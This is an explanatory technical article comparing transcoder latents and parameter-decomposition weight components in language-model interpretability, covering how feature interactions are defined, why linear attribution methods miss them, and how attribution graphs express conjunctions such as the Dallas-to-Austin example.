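# Feature interactions in transcoder circuits and in weight-component circuits

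## What are transcoder latents and weight components?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Researchers usually split the network into parts small enough to describe, then work out how the parts combine. Transcoders and parameter decomposition are two ways to split it. A transcoder is a wider substitute for one layer of the network, and researchers study its hidden units, which are mostly off. Parameter decomposition keeps the original layer and divides its weights, the numbers set by training, into pieces. The two methods produce similar diagrams of boxes joined by arrows, but a box represents a hidden unit in a transcoder diagram and a piece of the weights in a parameter decomposition diagram. The nonlinear steps of the computation also occur in different places.

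### The layer that both methods take apart

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running vector the residual stream, and described the layers as reading from it and writing to it. Each layer has two halves. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token by itself:

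x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

These two lines only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of what a later part reads came from one particular earlier part.

The MLP itself is short:

MLP(x) = W_up, then σ, then W_down; that is, W_down σ(W_up x)

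The up-projection W_up turns the stream vector into one number per neuron. The activation function σ then acts on each number separately. ReLU, the simplest choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The down-projection W_down turns the neuron values back into a vector of the stream's size. Without σ, the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix, so all of an MLP's nonlinear computation happens at the neurons. In the 67-million-parameter model that has been the main test case for weight components, the stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons.

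Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons poor units of explanation. The standard account is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. This overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present at once. Each feature is then spread across many neurons, each of which takes part in many features.

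### Transcoders and virtual weights

In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed without exploring it: train a second, much wider MLP to imitate the first, and penalise it for having many units on at once. Their transcoder is

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the original MLP, and each entry of z is the activation of one latent. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of latent i. The latent is active only when the dot product of this vector with x exceeds a threshold set by the bias. Column i of W_dec is the latent's decoder vector, which is multiplied by the latent's activation and added to the transcoder's output. Training minimises the squared difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, plus a constant λ times the sum of the activations. A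 larger λ gives fewer active latents but a less accurate approximation of the MLP's output.

A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, an older tool, and differs only in its training target. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, so its latents describe what the network represents at one place. A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, so its latents describe, or at least imitate, a step of computation. Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents of each kind from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which kind each was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents, which is too small a difference to favor either kind with samples of that size.

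Their main reason for wanting transcoders was the connection between latents in different layers. An earlier latent with activation z writes z times its decoder vector into the stream. A later latent takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector. The earlier latent's direct contribution to the later one's sum is therefore

z × (decoder of the earlier latent · encoder of the later latent)

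The bracket contains only weights, and no text can change it. This fixed number is the virtual weight between the two latents. (Most models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it; the virtual weight leaves that factor out.)

Suppose the stream had only three dimensions. Latent A, in an early layer, has the decoder vector (2, 0, 1). Latent B, in a later layer, has the encoder vector (1, 3, −0.5) and the bias −5. The virtual weight from A to B is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. Assume nothing else contributes to B's sum. On a token where A's activation is 4, A adds 6 to the sum, and B's activation is ReLU(6 − 5) = 1. On a token where A's activation is 2, A adds 3, and B's activation is ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. The virtual weight is the same on both tokens, A's activation differs, and the only nonlinear step is B's ReLU.

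No such fixed number exists for the original MLP, because the slope of its output depends on which neurons are on, and this varies from one input to the next. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that matters to some later feature on one prompt. From that prompt alone, nobody can tell whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether Polish surnames would fail to have it on other prompts. With virtual weights, one can list everything that could feed the later latent directly. The same method works on the vocabulary, where the dot product of a latent's encoder vector with each token's starting vector gives a score per token. For one latent in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which makes the latent's subject clear before one has looked at any text on which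 it fires.

However, a large virtual weight doesn't mean that the connection is ever used. Two latents that are never active on the same text can still have one, because the dot product doesn't take the data into account. Attribution graphs address this by working on one prompt at a time. They multiply each virtual weight by the earlier latent's activation to get the connection's contribution on that prompt. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer language model after replacing all its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent in this transcoder reads from one layer and has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

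Latents may differ less from neurons than the case for superposition suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) has the subtitle "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". In a case study on predicting the word "red", it describes two latents that split the activity of a single neuron. A combination of four neurons' weights could approximate their decoder vectors. The paper takes this as evidence that some latents isolate one clear concept by combining several neurons that are individually unclear. Four neurons are not many, however, and a single neuron would have been a tolerable starting point for latents like these. These individual cases do not show how common such latents are.

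### Splitting the weights

A transcoder has its own architecture, and that is the root of the objection to it from the other camp. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that a much wider replacement layer can carry out computations that the original layer has no means of carrying out, so that a good imitation of the output may come about by a different route. They would rather divide what is already there. For a weight matrix W they write

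W = U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Applied to a vector x, it gives U_c (V_c · x), which measures x along the direction V_c and writes the result along the direction U_c. For example, if V_c = (1, 0, −1), U_c = (2, 1) and x = (3, 5, 1), the dot product V_c · x is 2 and the output is (4, 2). The remainder Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, and training pushes it towards zero.

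Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form, so four aims guide the choice among them. The components should sum to the network's weights. Only a few of them should be necessary on any one input. The unnecessary ones should be removable in any combination, wholly or in part, without changing the output. Finally, each component should be simple, meaning that it uses as little of the network's machinery as possible. Without this last aim, the whole network could count as a single component.

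The second and third aims need a measure of how necessary each subcomponent is at each token. This measure is the causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1. Multiplying a subcomponent by any factor between g and 1 at that token should leave the output unchanged, so a subcomponent with g = 0 should be removable and one with g = 1 should need its full strength. A separate neural network, trained alongside the decomposition, predicts g from the internal activations of the model under study. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a factor between its g and 1, so one with g = 0.3 keeps between 30% and 100% of its strength. The loss measures how far the resulting output is from the original, and a further penalty on g discourages the network from assigning high values to every subcomponent.

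"In any combination" is a strict requirement. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both changes nothing, so under a test that only removed all the supposedly idle components together, both would count as idle. Removing just one changes the output, so under the stricter rule both count as important. The VPD paper calls this third aim mechanistic faithfulness and distinguishes it from faithfulness to the weights, which including Δ in the sum guarantees by construction.

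Causal importance also differs from activation. A subcomponent's activation is V_c · x scaled by the length of U_c. This activation can be large on a token where later layers cancel its effect and the subcomponent's causal importance is zero. Unlike a transcoder latent's activation, it can also be negative. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when V_c · x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Being rank one evidently does not guarantee that a subcomponent is simple, and they added a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often.

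### From APD to VPD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. Each APD component was a full set of weights for the network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory. To find which components were in use on an input, APD estimated each one's influence from gradients and kept the k highest, with k fixed in advance. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but only for a narrow range of settings.

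*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced a method, SPD, that needs much less computation than the earlier one. SPD introduced rank-one subcomponents and learned causal importance, and it shrinks subcomponents at random to test whether they can be removed. One of the paper's toy models compresses five features into a two-dimensional space. The compressing matrix has rank two, so a conventional factorisation would stop at two pieces. Given room for twenty subcomponents, SPD found five of non-negligible size, one for each feature. A decomposition can therefore have more subcomponents than the matrix's rank, and it must be able to in order to separate features in superposition.

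VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition, is the version that has been applied to a language model. The interpretability company Goodfire posted it in May 2026, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in October. It adds to SPD's random shrinking a search for the combination of removals that does the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They decomposed the other 24 matrices into a total of 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these ended up with any noticeable role, and an average of 205 had a causal importance above zero at each token.

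Other groups have since changed the method. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) train the pieces of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output instead of the whole network's, which let them decompose single matrices from larger models, including one from Qwen-3-8B. They describe a weight component by a direction it reads, a gate that determines whether it is active, and a direction it writes. On this description, they count the transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition in which the encoder vector supplies both the gate and the reading direction. The two are algebraically similar, but the gate in their formula is part of the computation, as the threshold is in a transcoder. In VPD, the causal importance only indicates which pieces could be removed, and the network itself runs without gates.

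### One computation, several pieces

SPD and VPD train subcomponents, each of which belongs to a single matrix. A separate clustering step then groups these into components. A component is meant to carry out one whole computation, from input to output, although summaries of this work often state this as fact. In APD it was at least possible by construction, because a component spanned every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found most subcomponents easy enough to interpret without clustering and seldom used it. Their clustering also compares causal importances only at the same token, so it could miss a computation whose pieces work at different positions, as the query and key pieces of an attention head often do.

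The difference between component and subcomponent matters for an MLP because no single subcomponent both reads from and writes to the residual stream. A subcomponent of the up-projection reads the stream and writes to the neurons' inputs, while a subcomponent of the down-projection reads the neurons' outputs and writes to the stream. One down-projection subcomponent in the third layer of the 67-million-parameter model is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a text smiley. Bushnaq and colleagues pointed its write direction at the token "o", which made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. They acknowledge that they chose a favourable example. The edit shows that the write direction controls what the subcomponent adds to the stream. Explaining why those neurons respond to a colon in an emoticon but not to one in a sentence would require studying the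 up-projection, since this subcomponent only reads the neurons' outputs.

The subcomponents of an MLP's input and output matrices also don't need to match one to one. The toy model of compressed computation has 50 neurons and has to compute y = x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. SPD split its input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the output matrix into 50, which were active together whichever input was present, and which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single component of rank 50. APD had earlier divided the same output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. The SPD paper attributes that result to a poor choice of the hyperparameter k. If this is correct, the finding of one component per function in both matrices was an artefact of APD's settings, even in a model this small.

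The nonlinear function σ lies between the two sides. A latent j of a transcoder, with virtual weights w_ji from the earlier latents, has the activation

z_j = ReLU(sum over i of w_ji z_i, plus the other contributions and the bias)

All the connections into it are linear, and the nonlinearity is inside the latent, applied once to the finished sum. For weight components, let a_c be the reading V_c · x of up-projection subcomponent c, and leave the small remainder Δ aside. The reading of a down-projection subcomponent d is then

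b_d = sum over neurons k of V_dk σ(sum over c of U_kc a_c)

Every subcomponent in this expression is linear. The nonlinearity σ is in the model's own neurons, between the subcomponents that write to them and those that read from them. Any of the 3,072 neurons can combine contributions from many up-projection subcomponents before applying σ.

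## What is a feature interaction, and why does linear attribution miss it?

In both transcoder latents and MLP neurons, the effect of one term in the sum can depend on the other terms. Comparing the two requires a definition of interaction that doesn't refer to either architecture.

### The mixed difference

Let f be any number that depends on two features A and B, such as a latent's activation or the score a model gives to a word. Measure f with both features present, with only A, with only B and with neither. The mixed difference is

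f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

Reordering the same four terms gives [f(both) − f(B only)] − [f(A only) − f(neither)]. This is the effect of adding A when B is present, minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. If the mixed difference is zero, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects and the features do not interact. A positive value means the features together raise f more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means they raise it less.

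Features usually vary in strength. If a and b are the two strengths and f is smooth, the quantity corresponding to the mixed difference is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b, the rate at which the slope of f in a changes as b grows. Integrating this derivative over the rectangle between the "absent" and "present" values gives the mixed difference. If the derivative is zero everywhere, f has the form g(a) + h(b).

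The measured interaction depends on the baseline, meaning the feature values that count as absent. For f = ab, the mixed difference between (0, 0) and (2, 3) is 6. If the baseline is (1, 1) instead, it is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. The interaction also depends on the scale of the output. The logarithm of ab is log a + log b, which has no interaction. A claim that two features interact is therefore incomplete without a specified baseline and output.

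### AND, OR and a product

Linear attribution assigns each feature a separate share of the output. The most common version is gradient times activation, which multiplies a feature's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that feature at the current input.

The first example is an AND function, y = ReLU(a + b − 1). Its value is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (1, 1), so the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. At (1, 1) the ReLU is on and both slopes are 1, so gradient times activation gives 1 to A and 1 to B. The bias contributes −1, which brings the total to 1, the correct output.

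The function y = a + b − 1, without the ReLU, has the same slopes at (1, 1), the same bias and the same output, so its attribution is identical. However, its values at the four points are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and its mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. Only the ReLU version contains an interaction, and an attribution computed at (1, 1) cannot distinguish the two functions. A second derivative computed at that point cannot distinguish them either, because the ReLU version is linear on each side of the line a + b = 1 and its second derivative is zero there. The interaction comes entirely from the jump in slope at that line.

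An OR function needs two ReLUs, as in y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1). It is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three points, so its mixed difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. At (1, 1) the slopes of the two ReLUs cancel, and both features get an attribution of 0 although the output is 1. Either feature alone gives an output of 1, so a small change in one of them doesn't change the output.

For the product y = ab at a = 2 and b = 3, the slope is 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b. Gradient times activation attributes 2 × 3 = 6 to a and 3 × 2 = 6 to b, which sum to 12, while the output is 6. It counts the joint effect once for each factor, so it would count the effect three times in a product of three factors.

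Interactions also occur in ordinary sentences, such as "Her acting never fails to impress", from a film review used in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Methods that score one word at a time credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although neither word is positive without the other. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that linear and gradient attributions between latents give only weak guarantees of generalization. For instance, in the AND example, the attribution at (1, 1) is exact at that point but would predict −1 instead of 0 at (0, 0).

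### What other tools return

The table shows the results of applying several other common tools to the same functions, with zero as the baseline. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for A and the second is for B.

| Tool | a + b − 1 at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 1) | OR at (1, 1) | Product at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| Single ablation | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
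| Integrated gradients | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 |
| Shapley value | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 |
| Joint ablation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mixed difference | 0 | 1 | −1 | 6 |

Single ablation sets one feature to its baseline and measures how far the output falls. It agrees with the gradient in these examples, but not in general. At (1, 0.5), the gradient of the AND function gives A a share of 1, but removing A lowers the output by only 0.5, because the output cannot fall below zero. Single ablation captures a real effect, but in the earlier examples it still gives the same numbers for the AND function as for the additive one.

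Integrated gradients moves all features together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. It averages each feature's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. For AND, both slopes are 0 in the first half of the line and 1 in the second, so each feature gets 0.5. For OR, the order is reversed and each feature again gets 0.5. The shares now sum to the total change in the output, which removes the double counting in the product. But AND, OR and (a + b)/2 all get the same attributions, even though (a + b)/2 has no interaction.

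The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an expansion that shows why it produces the same result here. Any function of features that are on or off is a sum of terms, one for each subset of the features. With two features, these are a constant, an effect of A alone, an effect of B alone, and a joint term equal to the mixed difference. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in it. In the AND function, each separate effect is 0 and the joint term is 1, so each feature gets 0 + 1/2 = 1/2. In the OR function, each separate effect is 1 and the joint term is −1, so each feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The attributions include the interaction, but we can't recover it from them. *Exact Computation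 of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that Shapley values provide no insight into interactions.

Joint ablation removes both features at once. Its result is informative only when compared with the two single ablations, since the joint loss is 1 for both AND and OR. The single losses sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, so the joint loss is smaller than the sum for AND and larger for OR. Joint loss minus summed single losses equals the mixed difference with its sign reversed. This reversal is easy to overlook when comparing papers, because some add features to an empty baseline and others remove them from the intact network.

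Shapley-type interaction indices assign a separate number to each pair of features. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) considers a function of two features whose output is x₁ plus a joint term I. Several popular indices give x₁ to one feature, 0 to the other and I to the pair, so for two features the index is the mixed difference. With more features, the mixed difference of a pair can depend on which others are present. The standard index, as *GRALIS* (2026) writes it, is a weighted average of the mixed difference over all subsets of the other features. For an AND of three features A, B and C, the mixed difference of A and B is 0 when C is absent and 1 when C is present, so the index for the pair is 1/2. The other two pairs also get 1/2. The index therefore assigns a moderate interaction to each pair, even though no pair has any effect without the third feature.

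### The cost of looking at every pair

A set of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets, so 16 features have 120 pairs and 65,536 subsets. The 205 subcomponents that VPD finds important on an average token form 20,910 pairs, and the number of subsets has 62 digits. All of that model's subcomponents together form about 757 million pairs. Testing a pair takes at least one joint ablation per prompt, in addition to the single ablations. Gradients are popular largely because they give attributions for all features in one backward pass.

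Kang and colleagues found that earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 input features. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions are large and that each involves few features. It masks sets of words chosen so that a decoding algorithm from telecommunications can identify the large interactions from the model's outputs. Their settings still imply tens of thousands of model runs for a 1,000-word text. They tested SPEX on the words and sentences of a prompt. Whether it would work as well on latents depends on how sparse the interactions between latents are.

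A test that takes less compute compares the effect of removing one part from the intact network with the effect of restoring it in a network running on a corrupted input. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort a circuit's connections into AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, whose inputs add together. They show that removal recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that restoration does the reverse. In the examples above, removing A changes the AND function by 1 and leaves the OR function unchanged, whereas adding A to an empty baseline leaves AND unchanged and changes OR by 1. For two features, the removal effect minus the restoration effect equals the mixed difference.

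For n features, this comparison takes about 2n runs instead of one for every pair. It gives the sum of all the interaction terms, of every order, that contain a given feature. A nonzero sum proves that the feature interacts with at least one other, but doesn't identify which. A sum of zero suggests that the feature has no interactions but doesn't prove it, because positive and negative terms can cancel.

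### Interactions measured between latents

Most measurements so far use the latents of sparse autoencoders. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that activations encode both which features are present ("feature identity") and how they combine ("feature integration"). Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict, from these latents, the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The second network has a linear part and a part built from products of pairs of latents. It avoids listing the pairs by using the fact that the square of a sum, minus the sum of the squares, is twice the sum of all pairwise products. A smaller autoencoder then split the second network's internal vectors into 7,500 "integration features".

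To test these, Claflin used a 2×2 design with texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. Claflin took integration feature 4022, whose activation depended most on the type of text, and fixed it at several multiples of its normal activation. Claflin then measured how the model's scores changed for four groups of words, including formal, unemotional words such as "perhaps" and "therefore" and casual, emotional words such as "totally" and "literally". In an analysis of variance, Claflin found an interaction between formality and emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). Changing the weights of the linear part produced no such interaction, and neither did changing an integration feature that was insensitive to the type of text.

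The four cells of this analysis are groups of output words, and the intervention changed one integration feature. Measuring a mixed difference between two latents would instead require switching an emotion latent and a formality latent on and off in all four combinations. The p-value of 0.027 is also weak support, because the feature was selected from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the same design. The reconstruction results suggest that products contribute little. When Claflin trained all the components together, the linear part alone reduced the distortion of the model's output distribution by 50.9%, the product part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%.

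*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) also puts products into an autoencoder, by adding terms for pairs and triples of latents to the decoder. Its motivating example is "Starbucks", whose meaning is not the sum of "star" and "coffee". Across four language models, simple classifiers that used the new latents scored about 8% better on average. The strength of the learned interactions hardly correlated with how often the latents occurred together (r = 0.06), so they are not just a record of frequent pairs. Reconstruction error stayed about the same, so the product terms describe the activations differently but not clearly more accurately. Like Claflin's work, *PolySAE* describes how latents combine to form an activation at one place in the network. To understand circuits, we need to know how later layers respond to two latents, which is a separate question.

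Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this response directly. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer, removed random subsets of them, and ran the rest of the network. They then scored the behaviour under study, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They fitted an additive model to 256 subsets and tested its predictions on another 128, then did the same with a model that added a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents. The experiments covered six behaviours in three language models with four to eight billion parameters.

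At later layers of each network, the additive model left a median of 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance unexplained, depending on the network and the behaviour. The pair terms explained more than half of this remainder in most of the 18 settings and improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all of them.

These small percentages should be compared with 33%, which is what a pure AND of two features scores on this measure. The four values of AND are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a variance of 3/16. The best additive fit, −1/4 + a/2 + b/2, misses each value by 1/4, which leaves a mean squared error of 1/16, or a third of the variance. OR gives the same result. Residuals close to 33% occur in earlier layers, where more of the network is still to come. At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, the additive model left 27% unexplained on prompts about facts, compared with 5.5% at layer 24. On a task that involved comparing numbers,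 it left 32% unexplained at layer 8 of Llama-3.1 8B.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the near-additivity is due to the latents themselves. They replaced the 16 latents' contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same total. The latents were closer to additive than the mixtures in all 18 settings, though the margin varied widely. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residuals were 2.2% for the latents and 12% for the mixtures. When they removed only half of each latent's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. Linear attribution thus works best for small changes and is less accurate for predicting the effect of deleting a latent, which is a large change.

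Additive prediction did much worse for steering, in which researchers add latents' directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. With 16 directions in Llama-3.1 8B, the additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy on a multiple-choice test unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. The pair terms made predictions worse in some subjects, including law, probably because the pairwise model was fitting noise, as each subject had only 100 questions.

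Variance over random subsets can also hide a strong interaction among a few parts, particularly where one part serves as a backup for another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, although it concerns attention heads rather than latents. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, which three heads normally supply. The right name starts with a lead of 2.57 over the wrong one. Removing the three heads one at a time lowers this lead by amounts that sum to 0.30, and removing all three together lowers it by 0.28. The heads look additive and unimportant here because other heads take over when they are gone. The two groups form an OR, and removing both has an effect far from the sum of the single effects. A test confined to the three main heads would not find this interaction.

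The opposite pattern appears in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which cites earlier pairwise tests by Kendiukhov on autoencoder latents in a biological model. Removing two latents from the same pathway always had a smaller effect than the sum of the two separate removals, with a median ratio of joint effect to sum of 0.74. The paper calls this redundancy. The term may be apt for other reasons, but subadditive effects alone do not establish it. If one latent were a backup for the other, removing both would have a larger effect than the sum, as with the heads in GPT-2. A smaller joint effect is what removal produces when two latents combine as an AND, or when one feeds the other in a chain.

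Weights can interact in the same way. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) removed rows of the weight matrices in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, including rows with weak individual effects. Summing the single effects predicted the results of new combinations no better than a constant (R² of −0.02). A fitted additive model reached 0.52, and adding pair terms raised this to 0.89. The gap is wide, though the test set had only 20 combinations.

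There is much less evidence for transcoder latents. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) looked for small sets of cross-layer transcoder latents that preserve a model's behaviour. Replacing one latent at a time often had no effect, which they attribute to redundancy and compensation among the latents. They therefore added pairs of latents to a corrupted baseline and measured synergy, the recovery from adding both latents minus the sum of the recoveries from adding each alone. In Llama-3.2-1B, a latent for tokens beginning with "J" had a synergy of +0.156 with a later latent for given names, and of −0.375 with a latent for "Jacob". The positive value fits an AND-like relation and the negative value fits an overlap, but both pairs come from a single case study.

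To limit computation, they tested only latents near the cutoff for inclusion, each with eight partners. Choosing latents by both synergy and gradient, rather than by gradient alone, improved the match to the original model when the circuit was limited to 50 latents per prompt. On the name-completion task, the divergence from the original output fell from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama-3.2-1B. At 200 latents, the two methods performed equally well, presumably because a larger selection includes most of the partners even if their interactions are ignored. A circuit selected by gradient alone would still not show which latents depend on each other.

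## How does a transcoder circuit represent "A and B"?

Transcoder circuits produce conjunctions in the same way as the AND function in the previous section, by applying a ReLU to a sum. Two earlier latents each add to a later latent's pre-activation, which is the sum it computes before applying its threshold. Neither contribution is large enough to reach the threshold alone, but the two together are. In an attribution graph, the arrows into the later latent represent these two contributions. They don't represent the conjunction, because it also depends on the later latent's threshold.

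### Building the graph

*Circuit Tracing* builds an attribution graph from one prompt and a cross-layer transcoder already trained on the model. The transcoder's latents replace the MLP neurons. Each latent uses JumpReLU, which outputs the pre-activation if it exceeds the latent's threshold and zero otherwise.

This replacement model is a rough copy. With 10 million latents, it chose the same next token as the 18-layer original in half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. Researchers therefore correct it for each prompt they study by holding some quantities at their values in the original model.

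One of these is the attention pattern, the weights that set how much each token takes from each earlier token. These weights depend on products of features at the two tokens, so freezing them hides those interactions, but it also makes whatever an attention head copies from one token to another a linear function of the residual stream. Researchers also freeze the normalisation divisor, a measure of the stream's overall size that most models use to rescale it. Every feature affects that size and so slightly changes how strongly the layer responds to all the others. Freezing the divisor removes this interaction from the graph too.

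The transcoder also leaves out part of each MLP's output. The largest transcoder trained on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error nodes add the missing part back as a constant. With these corrections, every activation and output score matches the original model's on this prompt. *Circuit Tracing* compares the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

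The edge from a source s to a target latent t is then

edge = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the source's activation, and w_st is the total weight of all linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. The route that stays in the residual stream contributes the fixed virtual weight. Routes through attention heads also depend on the frozen attention pattern, so their weights hold only for this prompt. Token embeddings and error nodes are sources as well, and we can treat their activation as 1. The edges into a latent add up to its pre-activation:

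h_t = sum over s of a_s w_st

a_t = h_t if h_t > θ_t, and 0 otherwise

The first equation is exact because every operation between the sources and h_t is now linear or constant. The threshold θ_t in the second equation is the only nonlinearity left between latents. The graph ends at the logits, which are the scores of the possible next tokens. Each logit is also a sum of edges. A softmax function outside the graph turns the logits into probabilities.

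Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then manually group latents with related meanings into "supernodes", which make up most of the boxes in the published diagrams.

### One set of edges, several rules

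Suppose latent A adds 3 to a later latent's pre-activation when it is active, latent B adds 4 when it is active, and nothing else contributes. The table gives the later latent's activation for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, the latent requires both inputs. With a threshold of 3.5, B alone is enough to activate it, and A matters only when B is present. With a threshold of 2, the inputs add. In all three cases, the attribution graph for a prompt that contains both inputs has an edge of 3 from A and an edge of 4 from B.

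The edges and the threshold together determine the rule. If the threshold is 5 and the pre-activation is 7, the latent has a margin of 2, so removing any source that contributes 2 or more switches it off. Anyone with access to the transcoder can do this calculation for every latent in a graph. The calculation covers only direct inputs, but removing A may also change latents between A and the target.

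A latent can represent "A and not B" with a negative edge from B, so that B's contribution pulls the sum below the threshold. A strict OR needs more than one latent, just as the OR function in the previous section needed two ReLUs.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe a real latent that works this way. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and then a transcoder for its MLP. One latent responds strongly only to newlines, and its strongest activations all occur in repeated blocks of declarations in computer code. Most of the evidence that the text is code comes from attention to earlier tokens such as "public" and ");", and this evidence is similarly strong on newlines and on other whitespace. The other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct weights to the latent, so it takes more evidence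 to activate the latent on them. The latent roughly represents "code, and not some other kind of whitespace".

The sizes of the weights are a poor guide to this rule. The latent's largest positive direct weights come from token positions, but position input through attention almost cancels them. The weight from the newline token itself is small. To find the rule, Turner and colleagues had to compare how much attention input each kind of token needed to activate the latent.

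### Texas and "say a capital"

A better-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In their graph, "Dallas" latents feed "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents feed "say a capital" latents. Both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the intermediate steps.

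"Say Austin" can naturally be read as a conjunction of "Texas" and "say a capital", since many texts involve only one of the two. Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting groups of latents in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin", left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated "California" latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

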